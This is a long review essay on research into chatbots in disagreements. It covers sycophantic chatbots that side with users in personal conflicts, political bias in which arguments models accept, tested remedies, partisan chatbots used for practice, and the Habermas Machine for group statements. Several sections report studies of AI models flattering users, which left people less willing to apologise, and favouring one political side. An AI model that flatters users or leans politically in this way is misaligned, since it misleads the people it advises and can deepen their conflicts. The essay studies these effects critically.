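The live chat is the best guide to what would happen to Colin. Its effects were the smallest, perhaps because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels, but an effect of a whole point is still large for one conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

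These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side, but its main finding is about how people experience human company over time.

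In the live chats, the disapproving model also criticized people whether or not they deserved it. Someone whose friend has treated them badly may be right not to apologize. The researchers had only one person's account of each real conflict, so they couldn't tell which participants deserved criticism. They also didn't test whether participants could state the other person's view.

Users are unlikely to notice the problem by themselves. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it had the same effect on how right they felt.

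None of these experiments followed both people in the same conflict, so it is an inference that separate chatbots push them apart, though a fairly safe one if each person becomes surer of being right and less willing to make the first move. It also matches what some couples report. In interviews for *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), one woman said that her partner's chatbot had made a conflict worse after receiving only his account. She warned of "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other".

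### Whose arguments a model accepts

Colin and Ruth may not get the same amount of support from their chatbots. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models respond to political arguments over up to five turns, and counted how often the model accepted or strengthened what the user had said. The arguments came from 5,376 real debates on Debate.org and from simulated users in nearly 150,000 further conversations.

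By the end of the real debates, the models accepted the arguments of 39% of left-wing users and 16% of right-wing ones. Most of that gap reflected other differences between the users, such as which side of the question they defended and how much they seemed to know, but 7.6 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for these.

The simulated users allowed a stricter comparison, because left-wing and right-wing users could defend the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it would burden workers and the other because it was state overreach. The models were still 13.6 points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. They also accepted more arguments from users who sounded like experts (51%) than from those who sounded poorly informed (41%).

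The researchers attribute this to the user's political orientation, but the users also gave different reasons, and the models may have been responding to those. Human checkers assessed whether the arguments were comparable in quality, but a model trained mostly on one kind of political writing could still give some reasons more weight. If so, a chatbot might be more likely to side with Colin if he mentions customers who can't walk far than if he complains that the council ignored local businesses, although he means both.

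This preference can change with training data. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of two models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with more right-leaning political content. In the smaller model, the left-wing advantage was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, it was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The study covered only Qwen and Llama models, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might behave differently.

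### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Tests on models alone | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Warning users about flattery | Not applicable | One large experiment |
| Hiding which party is the user | Rewriting the story in the third person | Apparently none |
| Asking for the other side's best reading first | A related training method | One small experiment with an opposing chatbot |
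| One shared conversation | Simulated debates | Role-play and small studies of couples |

Warning users that a chatbot may be biased towards them is the best-tested remedy, but it had the worst result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a very small benefit. The researchers suggest that chatbots could offer several perspectives or ask questions before validating anything, but they didn't test either idea.

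Colin could hide which party he is by calling the two people A and B and asking what each got right and wrong. A fairness test that doesn't identify the user uses the same principle. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. They had a model rewrite the user's story in the third person before answering, which worked less well than retraining the model.

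One reason may be that a one-sided story remains one-sided in the third person. The mother's night out is still "much-needed" even if the model changes "I" to "she". Colin's thread contains Ruth's own words, so hiding who the user is could work better for online arguments than for quarrels at home. He would need to paste in the whole thread and start a new chat, since some apps remember earlier ones.

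Colin could also ask, "What is the most reasonable thing she could have meant?" before he asks who was right. This is still only a proposal as a habit for users, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a related step into training. The model lists other people affected by the conflict and writes ten possible answers. It then predicts which answers each of those people, or the user, would find unacceptable, and learns to prefer answers that nobody would reject. This training reduced the share of blamed Reddit writers whom a model endorsed from 75% to 34%, and the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both narrators from 63% to 27%.

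However, a small Qwen model retrained in this way also blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. If each happened in about a quarter of the conflicts, its two verdicts still contradicted each other in roughly half of them, about as often as two coin tosses would. It also criticized more of the writers whom readers had cleared. A model trained to push back isn't necessarily better at working out who is right. The researchers also didn't test how people respond to it.

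In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more during the discussion, though they trusted the chatbot less. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. A chatbot that agrees with Colin might therefore make him more polite to Ruth, even while it makes him surer that she is wrong. An opposing chatbot also differs from a charitable one, which would explain what a particular opponent meant instead of arguing against the user.

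A model's interpretation of Ruth is also a guess. Zhang and colleagues had a model infer what 20 people had felt during a text argument with their partner, using the full chat log and both partners' notes. The participants changed or rejected 35% of the inferences about themselves. The researchers also cite 25 experiments in which people judged others more accurately after asking for their perspective, but not after trying to imagine it. The model's interpretation is probably most useful to Colin if he asks Ruth whether it is right.

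Two people can also use one chatbot together instead of each asking their own. Hale and Gratch found that an AI mediator addressing both sides could calm an invented dispute. Couples who shared a chatbot told Jiang and colleagues that it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings and not dwell on who was right. Those couples weren't quarrelling, though, and no study has randomly assigned people in a real argument to either separate chatbots or a shared one.

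A model can still be biased when both people are present. When Elbouanani and colleagues put both sides of the Debate.org debates into one conversation, the models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of comparisons and right-wing ones in 33%. The person who words the request may also have an advantage. On X, users already ask the chatbot Grok to settle disputes in public threads, where everyone can read its answer to a question that one person wrote.

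Zhang and colleagues' system, ASIDE, replays a couple's text argument as a cartoon rather than judging who is right. Thought bubbles show the model's guesses about their feelings. Each partner privately corrects the guesses about themselves, then edits the ones about the other person. Once both have finished, they watch the scene together and compare what each felt with what the other thought they felt. The order matters because some people in an early trial who started with their partner's feelings wrote down their own instead.

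Ten couples tried it on real past arguments. Their median confidence that they understood each other rose from 4.17 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale. The study had no control group, and people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. But the comparisons revealed some specific misreadings. One woman thought "let's cool down for a bit" meant the start of a long silence, but her partner had wanted only a short break before they continued talking.

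## Practising on a simulated opponent

Before she replies to Colin, Ruth could practise by interviewing a chatbot that plays a shopkeeper opposed to the cycle lane, or by arguing the shopkeepers' side herself. Either would be easier than approaching Colin, because nobody would judge her or remember what she said. Researchers have tested both kinds of practice on Americans, but they mostly measured whether people felt warmer towards opponents or changed their own opinions. They rarely checked whether people's beliefs about the other side became more accurate.

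### Interviewing a chatbot from the other party

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, use the term *synthetic contact* for a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other party. They ran five studies with a total of 3,960 Democrats and Republicans, one of which measured how accurately people guessed the other party's answers. In that study, 500 people rated six statements about green habits, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and guessed how a typical member of the other party would rate them. They then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a member of that party about environmental policy, and guessed again. The researchers also had the chatbots rate the statements.

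| Average rating of the six statements | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| What they said about themselves | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| What the other party guessed beforehand | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| What the chatbot playing one of them answered | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Democrats thought that a typical Republican cared little about the environment, whereas Republicans said they cared quite a lot. The Republican chatbot also understated their concern, but by less than half as much, so Democrats who believed it became more accurate. Their average error fell from 1.68 points to 1.05. Republicans started with a smaller average error, which fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

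This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice or from thinking about the subject for ten minutes. Democrats did improve slightly more when the chatbot's messages stayed closer to the six statements, which is some evidence that it helped. The answers treated as true were only what people recruited online said about themselves, and most of us overrate our own sense of responsibility.

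The researchers tested warmth more rigorously. They recruited 753 Democrats and analysed data from 679, excluding people who, for example, kept switching browser tabs. One group pretended to be nonpartisan policy researchers and interviewed a Republican chatbot about environmental policy. Another argued with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, and a third played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans at 29.2 on the 100-point feeling thermometer, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. The difference, nearly 0.6 standard deviations, is large for a ten-minute conversation.

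The argument about pets makes it unlikely that a pleasant chat on any topic would have had the same effect. Another model that rated the conversations scored the two chatbots as about equally friendly and the pet chatbot as slightly more empathic. But only one group had spent ten minutes discussing Republicans before saying how it felt about them, so its members could more easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

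The groups also ended up uneven, with 198 people in the Republican chat and 244 and 237 in the other two. If the groups started out equal, the exclusions removed about a fifth of the people who talked to the Republican chatbot and 3% to 6% of the rest. The researchers hadn't measured warmth beforehand, so they couldn't check whether the people who remained were friendlier to begin with. They did measure it beforehand in a later study of 1,104 Democrats. Five minutes with a Republican chatbot still raised warmth by about 10 points more than the pet chat. A week later the difference was about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The pooled results of the two studies with a follow-up suggest that a small effect lasted, mainly among the strongest partisans.

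People may also be more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a person. In another of the studies, 608 people repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation with an opponent and writing about their own death. On average, they were willing to write for 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent and 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot. The medians were much closer, at 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so most of the difference comes from a minority who strongly dislike talking to human opponents.

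Practising with a chatbot may make a real conversation with an opponent slightly less daunting. After a five-minute chat about either immigration or pets, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the political chatbot, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about pets.

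### An opponent who breaks expectations

Ruth expects shopkeepers to oppose the lane. If one told her he wanted it, she might revise her idea of shopkeepers in general. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of surprise on 1,983 Americans. Each person chose a political issue, wrote down their view, and exchanged a few messages with a chatbot. The chatbot represented either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared each combination with the most ordinary one, in which the chatbot represented the person's own party and agreed with them.

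Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them affected people most. They felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party, and thought its position on their issue was 11.3 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also reduced affective polarization, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. If Ruth became less polarized only because she felt colder towards the other cycling parents, Colin wouldn't benefit. People's opinions on the issue didn't noticeably change. At least a month later, almost all the effects had gone, although people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought that party was further from their own view.

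The closest match for Colin is a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with the user, and its effect is doubtful. It raised warmth by 2.3 points overall, but 37% of the people who talked to it didn't report that it mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because the researchers had told it to be civil. Among those who did report this, warmth rose by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. That comparison isn't fully randomized, because people who notice disagreement may differ from those who don't.

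Kim and colleagues measured where people thought the other party stood, but not whether they were right. Since people tend to exaggerate differences between the parties, a smaller perceived distance may often be more accurate. But the chatbot would have agreed with whatever the person had written, so its agreement was no evidence about real Republicans or Democrats. Participants seem to have sensed this, because they rated the chatbots that broke expectations as poor examples of the party they were meant to represent. The sample included more than 900 people from each party, so the researchers could have shown some of the written views to members of the other party and asked how much they agreed.

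All four conversations were political and civil, so a pleasant chat alone can't explain the differences between them. Enjoyment is also an unlikely explanation, because people were less satisfied with the opponent who agreed with them than with the member of their own party who did. But without a neutral chat for comparison, it is hard to say how much the agreeing opponent reduced division and how much the agreeing member of their own party sustained it.

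In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel varied the manner of a simulated opponent. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a chatbot argued against the person's view on a subject they felt strongly about, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct. Another used receptive language, and a third also asked questions and practised active listening. A control group had a pleasant chat about something nonpolitical, and everyone in the experiments knew they were talking to a machine.

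People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme opinions than the control group, so a good mood doesn't explain the change. People who talked to the listening chatbot also felt warmer towards humans who disagreed with them, and were more willing to talk to them, than people who talked to the firm one. In the first experiment, adding listening to receptive wording made no detectable difference, so the researchers dropped the version with receptive wording alone from the second.

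The chatbot's manner therefore seems to affect warmth, whereas even blunt arguments can moderate opinions. Ruth might not want her opinions moderated if she only wanted to know what shopkeepers think, and some chatbots are built to change opinions. The listening chatbot also increased *intellectual humility*, the recognition that one's own beliefs and knowledge have limits. That could make Ruth more inclined to ask Colin what he meant, but it wouldn't give her the answer. The experiments also didn't test whether people could state the other side's view.

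### Arguing the other side oneself

*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes a game based on that test, played by 203 students. Each student had to defend either their own side or the opposite side of an issue such as abortion rights or student debt relief. Some wrote an essay, and others debated for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat. Fellow students then judged who had argued best and who was pretending. To win the main bonus, a student had to be persuasive and seem sincere.

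In this game, the researchers paired debaters who privately held the same view and had one of them argue against it. The other debater was also practising on a simulated opponent, played by a person rather than a language model.

The table shows changes in warmth towards whichever side of the issue a student liked less. The figures appear to be in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 20 points on the thermometer.

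| What students did | Change immediately | Change about two weeks later | Students at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposite side | +0.45 | −0.15 | 13 |
| Debated for the opposite side | +0.26 | +0.37 | 46 |
| Wrote for their own side | −0.11 | −0.01 | 14 |
| Debated for their own side | +0.16 | +0.16 | 45 |

Writing for the other side had a larger effect than debating at first, but that effect faded, while the effect of debating was still present two weeks later. The researchers suggest that defending a position against live objections makes people think about it more deeply. This is plausible, but 13 writers are too few to show that the effect of writing disappeared. The four groups' changes in warmth also didn't differ significantly at either time. The researchers didn't randomize who wrote and who debated, and they ran the debates in the 2023–24 academic year but the writing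 sessions in autumn 2024, around a presidential election.

The evidence on opinions is stronger. Two weeks later, 48% of the students who had debated for the opposite side had moved towards it, as had 46% of those who had written for it. Among students who had argued for their own side, the figures were 33% for debating and 14% for writing. If Ruth tried this exercise, she might be persuaded by arguments she had come up with herself.

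The game had no neutral chat as a control. The closest comparison is with students who had the same kind of conversation but argued for their own side. Students who switched sides didn't show a significantly larger change in warmth toward their opponents. The study also didn't measure how accurately students understood their opponents. The closest measure is whether judges thought they were sincere, but students who passed as sincere didn't warm to their opponents noticeably more than those who were caught. The ability to imitate opponents may be largely separate from liking them, although the estimates are imprecise.

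### Getting to know a caricature

The main objection to this practice is that people may come to like or understand someone who doesn't exist. Models often exaggerate what each party believes, and both chatbots in the accuracy study were more extreme than the people they represented. Lira Luttges and colleagues reply that a chatbot only has to be less wrong than the person learning from it. That is a good defence for most of the Democrats in their study. But a Democrat who had already guessed 3.6 for Republicans would have increased her error from about 0.1 to 0.6 by believing the chatbot. Ruth wouldn't know whether the chatbot was more accurate than she was.

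A caricature can also be too kind. For the later studies, the researchers told their chatbots to be warm, to have a sense of humour and to admit where their own side gets things wrong. Colin may not do any of this. After a pleasant chat with an imaginary shopkeeper who admits that the road is dangerous, Ruth might feel well disposed towards shopkeepers in general but be even more annoyed by Colin. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

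Even a perfectly average shopkeeper might not share Colin's reasons. Ruth could usefully ask Colin whether the reasons she learned from the chatbot were his, but assuming they were would be harmful.

Practice with a chatbot may also be too easy. Lira Luttges and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which members of opposing parties talked to each other. Those who described their perfect day became less polarized, but those who debated their disagreements did not. The researchers suggest that people find political disagreement easier to discuss with a chatbot because it can't judge them. If they are right, practising with a chatbot leaves out the judgement that makes a real argument difficult.

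Researchers would have to follow people into a real argument to show that the learning transfers. The immigration study came close, because everyone who chose to talk to a member of the other party then did so. But it reports only whether people made that choice, not what either person understood afterwards.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to practise on a simulated opponent, to chat with an equally friendly bot about pets, or to read a short list of what real opponents say in surveys. A few days later, everyone would discuss the issue with a real opponent. Nobody should be able to opt out of this discussion, since practice may change who agrees to take part. Each person would then write down their opponent's view, and the opponent would accept or correct it.

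If the people who had practised needed fewer corrections than those who had talked about pets, the practice would have taught them something about real opponents. If the people who had read the list did just as well, the chatbot conversation would be unnecessary. The researchers could also check the corrections against the practice transcripts. Suppose Ruth wrote that Colin was worried about deliveries, and he crossed it out. If the imaginary shopkeeper had complained about deliveries, Ruth probably got the idea from the practice conversation.

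## The Habermas Machine: drafting a statement that opponents will endorse

A *group statement* is a text, drafted from the separate opinions of people who disagree, that all of them can endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known system for writing one and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of democracy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British adults, using questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talked to each other. On Station Road, Ruth and Colin would each write to the machine in private and then see only a paragraph meant to represent everyone who had written.

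### From private opinions to a joint text

The groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. They knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

| Step | What happens | What it might look like on Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Each person privately writes 10 to 200 words | Colin writes about customers who can't walk far, and Ruth about the van |
| Drafts | A language model writes 16 candidate statements | Some keep the parking, some remove it, and some keep a few bays |
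| Predicted rankings | A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts | It predicts that Colin would put a draft that keeps the parking first |
| Simulated election | A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner | A draft that keeps two disabled bays wins |
| Real vote | The system repeats the last three steps to get several winners, which the group ranks | The five residents choose one |
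| Critiques | Each person privately criticizes the group's choice | Ruth objects that it doesn't mention a kerb |
| Revision | The system drafts again, using the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and the group votes again | The new statement includes a kerb |

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, which the researchers trained further on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. The predicting model is a much smaller version of Chinchilla. It gives each draft a score for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one draft to the other:

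*chance that Colin prefers draft A to draft B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%. During training, the researchers adjusted the model until these chances fitted real participants' rankings. The model can then estimate from Colin's paragraph alone how he would rank a draft he has never seen.

The predictions and the election seem to matter more than the drafting. The researchers' follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that when they tried removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result. Many models can write a reasonable compromise, but it is harder to know which of 16 reasonable compromises five particular people will accept.

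### Counting the votes

Suppose five residents rank three drafts. Draft X keeps all the parking, Z removes all of it to make room for a kerb, and Y builds the kerb but keeps two disabled bays.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and another trader | X | Y | Z |
| Ruth and another parent | Z | Y | X |
| A retired neighbour | Y | X | Z |

The Habermas Machine uses the *Schulze method*, which compares the drafts two at a time. Ruth, the other parent and the neighbour prefer Y to X, so Y beats X 3 to 2. Colin, the other trader and the neighbour prefer Y to Z, so Y also beats Z 3 to 2. A draft that beats every other draft wins, so Y wins, even though it would come last with one vote if only first choices counted. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, for example when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares chains of victories,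 treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.

The Schulze method also prevents near-duplicate drafts from hurting each other's chances. In a first-choice vote, if ten of the 16 drafts were slightly different versions of Y, Y's supporters could split among them and let X win.

The retired neighbour's vote decides both of Y's contests. Colin ranks the drafts X, Y, Z and Ruth ranks them Z, Y, X, so if only those two vote, every contest is a 1–1 tie. The rule uses only the order of the drafts, so the result is the same whether Colin finds Y nearly as good as X or nearly as bad as Z. With two opponents, the election can't find a compromise by itself. It would help only if the drafting model wrote a statement that both preferred to the alternatives, or that one preferred and the other liked just as much as the alternatives.

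An earlier version of the system used predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings, which does work for two people. Suppose the model predicts these scores out of 7:

| Draft | Colin | Ruth | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Y wins whether the rule picks the highest total or protects whoever is least satisfied. But Tessler and colleagues point out in their follow-up that both rules assume one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and give people a reason to exaggerate. If Colin wrote that losing twelve spaces would be as bad as losing them all, the model might lower his score for Y to 1. Y's total would then fall to 6, and Y would lose to both of the others. Rankings limit the effect of such exaggeration, but people can still misstate their opinions, and the researchers don't know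 how much that would distort the results.

### Statements by novice mediators

The research involved 5,734 people. About 2,500 of them seem to have supplied training data, and each test involved hundreds of people. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus for every statement they wrote that the group preferred.

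Participants preferred the machine's statement to the amateur human mediator's 56% of the time, which is a small advantage. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took minutes, and the researchers consider this speed more important than the advantage in quality. The mediators couldn't revise their statements in response to critiques, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare over a longer exchange.

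Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless reports that outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". That may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a statement that doesn't reflect its writer's opinion can still misdescribe Colin's.

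Critiques improved the statements. In three large tests, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine was given them for only some of the new statements. People ranked those statements higher than the ones written without their critiques. A mediator on Station Road could use this step even with two people, since a critique also lets Colin say that the statement gets his view wrong.

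### Whether people moved closer together

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers then calculated how united each group was:

*group agreement = larger side's share of the group − smaller side's share*

A group split four to one scores 60 points (80% − 20%), and a group split three to two scores 20. In the three large tests, which involved 1,692 people, group agreement rose by 9, 9 and 6 points. If one person moved from the smaller side to the larger in one of every five discussions, agreement would rise by 8 points on average. In the first test, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

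To test whether learning what others thought was enough to increase agreement, the researchers had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Group agreement didn't change. This result is interesting because many proposals for improving online debate assume that people will move closer together if they see each other's reasons. However, these participants also skipped the critiques, so they spent less time thinking about the question. That might explain some of the difference between them and the groups that received a statement.

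Reading a good joint statement may be enough to produce this effect, whoever writes it. In the comparison with human mediators, opinions converged about as much when the group preferred the human's statement as when it preferred the machine's.

Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of discussions and said they had moved closer to the group in 30%. Yet in two thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. It's hard to tell how much of this preference came from persuasion. Some may have thought the machine had simply put their view better, as many writers did when they compared their own political paragraphs with AI versions.

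None of this shows that participants understood each other better. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the study didn't measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed, or whether they came away understanding or respecting opposing views. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but people can feel they have learned about a view without having learned anything accurate.

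The method might even conceal what someone thinks. Suppose the winning statement asks the council to consider "residents with limited mobility". Ruth may agree with this without finding out that it was Colin's point. She would then have endorsed his main concern while still believing he puts parking ahead of children's lives.

### How much the minority counted

A machine that maximizes endorsement could simply write what the majority thinks. To check, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line from the numbers for "No, I disagree" to those for "Yes, I agree" and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

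*statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position*

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its weight (*w*) rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. If the minority's opinions were at −1 on the line and the majority's at +1, the revision would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority. This makes sense if the first draft suited the majority and most of the complaints came from the minority. People still preferred the revised statements overall, so the machine wasn't just pleasing one side at the other's expense.

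This is reasonable evidence that the machine doesn't ignore minorities, but the measurement is crude. An opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the position. A text's place on the line also shows only which side it is on, not the reasons it gives. Two statements could fall at the same point even if one mentions customers who can't walk far and the other doesn't. Other research on summaries has found that models tend to drop unusual opinions, and this test wouldn't detect such omissions.

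Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The larger side grew in about 30% of discussions and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no significant link between this shift and how many of the statements favoured the majority.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

A *citizens' assembly* brings together a representative sample of the public to discuss policy, usually after hearing from experts. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class, and had them discuss nine questions online in three weekly sessions, without hearing from experts. Agreement within groups rose by about as much as in the other tests. On some questions, the midpoint of the whole assembly's views also moved, so there was *drift* as well as convergence.

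| Position | Supported it before | Supported it after | Evidence that ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could have been due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine questions, one or two of the weaker results might be flukes.

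A pull towards the majority could explain the result on prisons, since 60% of people already wanted fewer prisoners. It explains the asylum result less easily, because supporters began as a minority, although they may still have outnumbered opponents if many people were neutral. The researchers suggest that people reached a common position by deliberating freely, as Habermas proposed. Alternatively, the machine may have written more persuasively for one side.

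To test whether the machine was pushing people towards a position, they calculated how often its statements to each group were more favourable to that position than the group's middle opinion was. If it was pushing people, groups that received more of these statements should have moved further towards the position. The link was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, p = 0.15). The 95% range runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data fit anything from no influence to a fairly large one.

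The test could also miss some kinds of bias. If the machine's statements leaned towards easier asylum equally in every group, comparing groups would reveal little. A statement could also match the group's middle opinion exactly but present one side's arguments more skilfully. The paper's summary goes further than the evidence when it reports that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". Settling the question would have required a control group that discussed asylum without the machine, or with a human mediator, and the assembly had no such group.

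### Whether agreement is the right goal

The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine is designed around the wrong idea of democracy. It takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that satisfies most of them. In *deliberative democracy*, people are supposed to give each other reasons in public and may change what they want as a result. The machine's users only write an opinion, rank some statements, write a critique and rank more statements, all in private.

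Palomo Hernández also objects that the process always ends with a winning statement, so it can't end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable. He thinks the winning statement should remain open to challenge, rather than being treated as the finished result of a discussion. He adds that a model and its designers chose the topics. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate questions, and the researchers removed some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. But he accepts that people could use the same machine on questions they had chosen themselves.

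Habermas himself didn't like the idea either. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. Palomo Hernández explains that the researchers confused a condition of discussion with its result. For Habermas, people in a real discussion must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but he didn't think that they would or should always reach it. The philosopher Alessandro Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a machine can generate.

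The researchers had anticipated part of this objection. In the original paper, they write that a group statement can contain a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with all of it. In the follow-up, they say "common ground" can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement could set the agenda for the next discussion or for a vote. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to accept, change or reject. This answers the complaint that the machine closes the debate, at least if officials treat the statements as proposals.

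Three statements that both Ruth and Colin might endorse show why the disagreement matters:

| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Platitude | "We all want Station Road to be safe and its shops to do well." |
| Compromise | "The council should build a kerb and keep two disabled bays." |
| Agreed disagreement | "The road is dangerous for children, and some customers can't walk far. We disagree about whether the other twelve parking spaces should go." |

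The third statement would best help them understand each other, because it includes the point each of them missed. So Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the machine can't end in disagreement. But nothing in the design favours the third statement over the first. The machine picks the statement it predicts people will rank highest, which could be a platitude because hardly anyone objects to one. The outside judges did find its statements for groups of five informative, but in the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues concede that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

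They suggest handling a thousand people by dividing them into a hundred groups of ten, writing a statement for each group, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could check each stage. But Colin's point would have to survive three rounds of summarizing, and it would be easy to lose in any of them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different objection, that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how organized factions compete for power in politics. If the council promised to follow the machine's statement, a traders' association could tell its members what to write. The participants in these experiments had no such reason to be strategic, since their answers wouldn't affect the voting age. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered.

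### Who would agree to take part

A group statement represents only the people who contribute to it, and some may stay away because a machine is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about public discussions in which a person or an AI system did tasks such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. Each participant read about six tasks, three of them randomly assigned to the AI, then rated how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the discussion to be.

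| Rating | Effect of giving the task to AI | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.30 | 1.98 |
| Expected quality | −0.29 | 1.29 |

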